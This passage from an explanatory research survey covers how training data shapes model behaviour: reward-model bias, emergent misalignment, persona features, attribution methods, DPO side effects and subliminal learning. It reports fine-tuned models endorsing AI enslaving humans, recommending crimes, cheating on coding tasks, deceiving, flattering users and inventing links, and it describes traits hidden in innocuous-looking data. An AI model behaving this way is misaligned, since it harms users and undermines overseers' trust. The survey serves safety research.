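Simpler methods can reduce the same kind of bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* fine-tuned models on pairs of contrasting examples written for biases named in advance. Average miscalibration relative to human preferences fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no overall loss on the original RewardBench. This method requires someone to know what the bias is, whereas patterning needs only a benchmark on which the bias shows. Patterning's weights also did more than penalise length. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the pairs by length alone,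 Hard accuracy ended up above Easy accuracy and the score on RewardBench 2 fell much further than with patterning.

Collecting more data has worked far better than either. Wang and colleagues cite an 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on a collection of 40 million preference pairs, that scored 93.5% on Hard comparisons, while their own scored 56.6%. Patterning is therefore most attractive when new data are unavailable or too expensive, but it also takes substantial compute. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and each new target requires retraining.

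SteerRM achieved a similar gain without retraining by working on the model's internals. It uses sparse autoencoders to find features related to formatting and suppresses them while the reward model runs. Its best reported improvement on Hard comparisons is 13.2 points, though in a different model.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its own actions, so there is no fixed set of examples to reweight. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) suggests measuring how an agent responds to changes in the reward or in its starting situations.

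Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, changed the starting situations in a simple grid game where a mouse looks for cheese. In 40% of games the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agents typically began by moving up or left at random, then learned to head for the corner, and only later to head for the cheese. An agent that stops at the middle stage has learned the wrong goal, although it often finds the cheese.

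Early in training, the susceptibilities singled out a small group of starting positions with the cheese one square from the corner and the mouse along one of the adjoining walls. The researchers suspected that these positions helped agents move on to the final stage, so they retrained without them. As a control, they removed the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner.

| Training | Agents that learned to head for the cheese |
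|---|---|
| All starting positions | 91.4% |
| Without the control positions | 89.0% |
| Without the positions singled out | 67.0% |

The susceptibilities had identified training situations that mattered for generalisation before the agents could generalise. But the experiment made the outcome worse, and the researchers chose the positions by inspecting a plot, not by using the pseudoinverse. Nobody has yet shown that adding more of these positions would help.

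A second experiment changed how agents worked internally. When the cheese and the mouse could start anywhere, agents learned to reach the cheese from every side, but their susceptibilities often suggested that they handled one or two directions more simply than the rest. These directions varied with the random seed. Elliott and colleagues then replaced 30% of the starting positions with ones in which the mouse was directly to the right of the cheese. After this change, 77 of 100 agents handled only that direction more simply, compared with around 15% before.

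To check that such differences were real, the researchers altered the agents' activations as if the cheese were on the opposite side of the mouse. Agents were harder to mislead in the specially treated directions. But in agents trained with the cheese in the corner half the time, two directions were harder to disrupt in nearly every case, even when they had not stood out in the susceptibilities, so the susceptibilities had captured only part of the difference.

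## What do both approaches show about surprising effects of fine-tuning?

Patterning starts from an effect that researchers want, but fine-tuning a large language model sometimes has a large unwanted effect. These cases are useful for comparing explanations because the fine-tuning dataset is often small enough to read, and researchers can examine the same model before and after training.

### Emergent misalignment

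In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws the users hadn't asked for. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it argued that AI should enslave humans. This effect is called emergent misalignment. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Betley and colleagues reported it in about 20% of responses from GPT-4o and about 50% from the later GPT-4.1. Such rates are hard to compare between studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or its scoring threshold substantially shifts the rate for the same answers.

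Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that users had requested for a harmless educational purpose. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that neither dataset produced the effect.

This is another case of underspecification. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful fits the training data, and so does a model that has become malicious in general. Surprisingly, training often produces the second kind of model.

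*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonish ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer.

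Harmless training examples can also make models misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), models became misaligned after training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

### The same answers in a different context

The educational control suggests that the effect depends on both the answer and what the model can infer from its context. Tan and colleagues turned this into a method called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

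In their simplest test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals.

The same method worked against emergent misalignment. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples sharply reduced misalignment from datasets about insecure code, unpopular tastes and cheating on tasks. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. A placebo instruction about writing code, which didn't mention flaws, did not have this effect.

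Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change in general. This could work as follows. Suppose the model chooses between a secure and an insecure line of code and gives the insecure one a probability of $p$. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a training example with the insecure line pushes up that line's score in proportion to $1-p$. If the instruction raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.1.

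This explanation implies that an instruction works because of what the model already associates with it. To test this, the researchers taught a small model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then used these sentences as inoculations. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect. So this data-based explanation depends on facts about the network.

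Inoculation doesn't remove the trait completely. Inoculated models still occasionally gave misaligned answers, and some instructions could bring the behaviour back, including one that was about writing code and did not mention malice. The model may have learned to show the trait only in certain contexts.

### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for something that could connect bad code or advice with general malice. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and proceeded in three steps:

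1. They measured each feature's activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, which is called steering, and looked for features that made the model misaligned. They also subtracted directions from misaligned models to see whether this restored normal behaviour.
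3. They examined which texts most strongly activated the ten features with the largest effects.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several other features responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

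They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. A character who gives bad advice makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so strengthening that character lowers the loss. The character's other habits then also appear in answers to unrelated questions. *Follow the Gradient* summarises a related argument that the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than a narrow one. If so, the inductive bias towards the broad solution comes from pretraining. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the question as open.

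The misalignment was easy to reverse, which fits this account. Fewer than 200 examples of secure code reversed it, and a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. But a single persona can't explain all the results. Training on insecure code led to more answers expressing a desire for control, while training on bad advice led to more harmful recommendations. Steering with the toxic persona produced illegal suggestions but did not increase factual errors.

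### What did each explanation predict?

Researchers developed both explanations after the discovery of emergent misalignment, so neither predicted the effect itself. The prediction about Bob and Alice came from the training-data approach and was about which instructions would work.

The toxic persona feature gave an earlier warning than tests of the model's answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of right and wrong answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature's activity had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. In another experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also scored zero on the main test, but the feature was more active than before, and the model was more deceptive on other tests.

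These warnings required inspecting a trained model, and the researchers had found the feature by studying models that were already misaligned. They could also find the relevant features from activity on the fine-tuning data alone, without the test questions. But they knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and they would not know that for an unforeseen problem.

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, can give a warning before any fine-tuning. A persona vector $v$ is the average difference between the model's activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. For a training example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, let $y'$ be the answer that the model would have given by itself. The example's projection difference is

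$$v \cdot \big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

where $a$ stands for the activations. A high value means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer. If the two activations along $v$ are 0.8 and 0.2, the difference is 0.6, so the example should strengthen the trait. If both are 0.8, the difference is zero, since the model already answers that way.

### Tracing personas to pretraining text

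If the personas come from pretraining, researchers might be able to find the texts that produced them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Steering with a single feature raised the rate to 62% in one previously aligned model, whereas steering with randomly chosen features almost never caused coherent misalignment.

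They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The effect therefore depends on the form of the text, or the style of machine-written answers, as well as on the subject.

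Reading data through a model's features can therefore mislead, because a document can strongly activate a feature without having the training effect one would expect from it. The search also couldn't show which documents originally created the features, since the developers haven't published these models' pretraining data and the researchers had to use a substitute.

### Concept Influence

To find out with influence functions why a model became malicious, one would have to choose a particular malicious answer, and the method might then find examples that merely share its words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a direction $v$ inside the model, such as a persona vector or a sparse autoencoder feature. The influence of training example $z$ becomes

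$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation on a test input $x$. This estimates how extra weight on $z$ would change the activity along $v$.

Simpler methods are approximations to this formula. The first simplification ignores the Hessian $H$. The remaining formula contains a kernel $M$, a version of the neural tangent kernel that compares the training example with the test input by their activations instead of their outputs. Ignoring $M$ as well gives roughly the projection difference. An even simpler method, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer and uses only the training answer's activity along $v$.

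| Method | What it estimates or measures | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | effect on a chosen answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | effect on activity along $v$ | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | activity along $v$, compared with the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | activity along $v$ | 57 seconds |

The first two times don't include preparing the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger.

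To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty maths solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by each method, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the models and had a language model rate how "evil" their answers were from 0 to 100. Concept Influence separated the harmful examples best on all four datasets. Training on all the insecure-code data gave a score of about 1, but training on the most influential 10% to 20% gave about 10.

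The vector filter and projection difference take less computation than ordinary influence functions and often did about as well. They were much less reliable on the maths data, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. Maths mistakes have little in common with the questions that reveal malice, and both methods ignore $M$, the part of the formula that relates the two kinds of input.

The ranking was different on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on human-written conversations from the OpenAssistant project, which raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. That was the best result of any method, including Concept Influence.

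All these methods require someone to choose the trait first. Their results also suggest that a small part of the data can cause most of the harm in fine-tuning, but *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept. The difference may be because fine-tuning mostly strengthens a direction that already exists, while the earlier study tested which data were needed to form one.

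### Predicting the effects of preference data

The interpretability company Goodfire tried to predict a model's changes without choosing a trait in advance. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 such pairs. Their main method works as follows:

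1. Before DPO, run all the answers through the model, record which sparse autoencoder features are active and group related features into concepts.
2. Group the pairs by the concepts that occur in either answer, regardless of which answer was preferred.
3. Within each group, measure how much more often each concept occurs in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Subtract the same difference for the rest of the data, because preferred answers may be longer in general and so activate more features.
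4. Predict that concepts with a large positive difference will become more common after DPO, and those with a large negative one less common.

They then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The predictions accounted for most of the variation in how much the concepts changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second method, which looks for effects limited to certain kinds of prompt, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of these kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data.

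The higher figure is impressive but doesn't show that the method can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The test prompts came from Dolci, and the researchers used the same features to make the predictions and to check them. DPO also directly rewards a model for producing whatever distinguishes preferred answers, so one would expect a fairly close match. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, argues that reading data through the model has an advantage over asking another language model to read it, because the other model can only guess what the first will learn. The main experiments don't compare the two approaches.

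The method showed that many preferred answers in Dolci comply with harmful requests, often ones framed as fiction. After DPO, the model refused fewer harmful requests on separate safety benchmarks. On some prompts that asked for help with sensitive matters, DPO made the model add many more links to its answers, nearly all of them invented. The model also learned to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions. A developer who relied on general sycophancy tests would have missed this, because the results hardly changed.

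Bhalla and colleagues use a standard result to explain why the model before training matters. Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r$ the reward implied by the preferences. The ideal result of training is

$$\pi_*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one. Suppose answers with links get a reward that multiplies their odds by four. A model that adds links 10% of the time would then do so 31% of the time, while one that adds them 0.1% of the time would rise only to 0.4%. The same preferences can visibly change one model and hardly affect another.

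The formula also suggests that subtracting a term for the unwanted concept from the reward could prevent an unwanted change. This worked best for restoring refusals of harmful requests, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement there, in contrast to the results of Tan and colleagues.

Preventing one change without affecting others was harder. The formula treats the concepts in a reward as independent, but discouraging bold text also affected tables and emojis. Of four unwanted behaviours tied to particular prompts, only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. The model still became more willing to write a strange genre of fan fiction after the researchers filtered out the matching examples. They found many more examples in the data from an earlier stage of training, so other preference pairs may have strengthened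 an existing habit.

### Subliminal learning

All these methods look for a trait in what the data express. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a case in which people can read all the data without finding it, and called it subliminal learning. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, an experiment typically has four steps:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
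2. Remove every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model, on the remaining number sequences. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats much more often than before. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, so the trait isn't encoded in a hidden meaning of individual numbers. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model.

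The linear model used earlier shows why the starting point can matter. Let the "trait" be the output on the input (1,1). A teacher starts with weights (0,0), learns to output 1 on that input, and ends with weights (0.5, 0.5). Two students then learn to copy only the teacher's output on (1,0), which is 0.5.

| Student's starting weights | Output on (1,1) before | Weights after training | Output on (1,1) after |
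|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), same as the teacher | 0 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | (0.5, −2) | −1.5 |

Both students start with the same output on (1,1) and train on the same data, but the first acquires half of the teacher's trait, while the second moves in the opposite direction.

For a neural network, a similar argument holds for one small step. Let $\Delta$ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the slope of the output on an unrelated input with respect to the weights. If the student has the same starting weights, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\cdot\Delta$. A gradient step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by $\eta\,(J\cdot\Delta)\,J$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

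$$\eta\,(J\cdot\Delta)^2 \geq 0$$

So the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. If the teacher got its trait from one gradient step, then to a first approximation the student's step can't weaken that trait. If the student and teacher start with different weights, the difference in their outputs also reflects the difference between those weights, and the guarantee no longer holds.

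*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses kernels to analyse the same effect in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has extra outputs that play no part in classification. A student trained only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise still becomes better than chance at recognising digits. Both kinds of output depend on the same earlier layers, so the student can match the extra outputs only by changing weights that also affect classification. The theory correctly predicts that transfer requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, and that it depends on the number of extra outputs.

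The guarantee covers only the first step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found in a similar experiment that the student's steps stayed weakly aligned with the trait throughout training, and that this alignment helped cause the transfer.

### Subliminal learning in language models

The argument about starting weights doesn't explain which traits a language model will pass on. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that much of the explanation is a single direction in the model's activations. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed this vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, the students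 acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect.

This makes it possible to predict whether a trait will transfer before training the student. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the teacher's vector to the original model and measured how often it named the animal. This rate had a correlation of 0.75 with how often the trained students named the animal. For the four animals where adding the vector had no effect, the trait did not transfer at all. The vectors also help to explain why transfer between different models usually fails. A vector from one model made that model better at predicting its own trait-influenced numbers, but it helped much less across models and in one case made the predictions worse.

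Subliminal learning also depends on details of training unrelated to the data. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and that neither transferred when they trained all the weights. The system prompt, the general instruction at the start of a conversation, also made a large difference. The table shows how often students trained at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves.

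| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile. However, Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The rule about shared starting models also has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing preference data by how well they agree with a teacher that has the trait. Data chosen this way can pass the trait to different models.

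The effect of fine-tuning on a dataset therefore depends on the network. Training on the same list of numbers can make one model prefer wolves and leave another unchanged, so inspecting the numbers alone can't reveal their effect. Someone who also has the model can learn more, for instance by using text optimisation to recover a hidden trait from the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits without the training data, by comparing the student's change in weights with directions for words in the original model.

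*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) takes another approach, comparing the weight changes that several datasets from the same teacher produce. Averaging these changes should cancel out what is specific to each dataset and leave the trait. This assumes that the teacher left the trait in every dataset to a similar degree, and that the trait doesn't help with the tasks, since a trait that did help would be difficult to distinguish from an ordinary skill.
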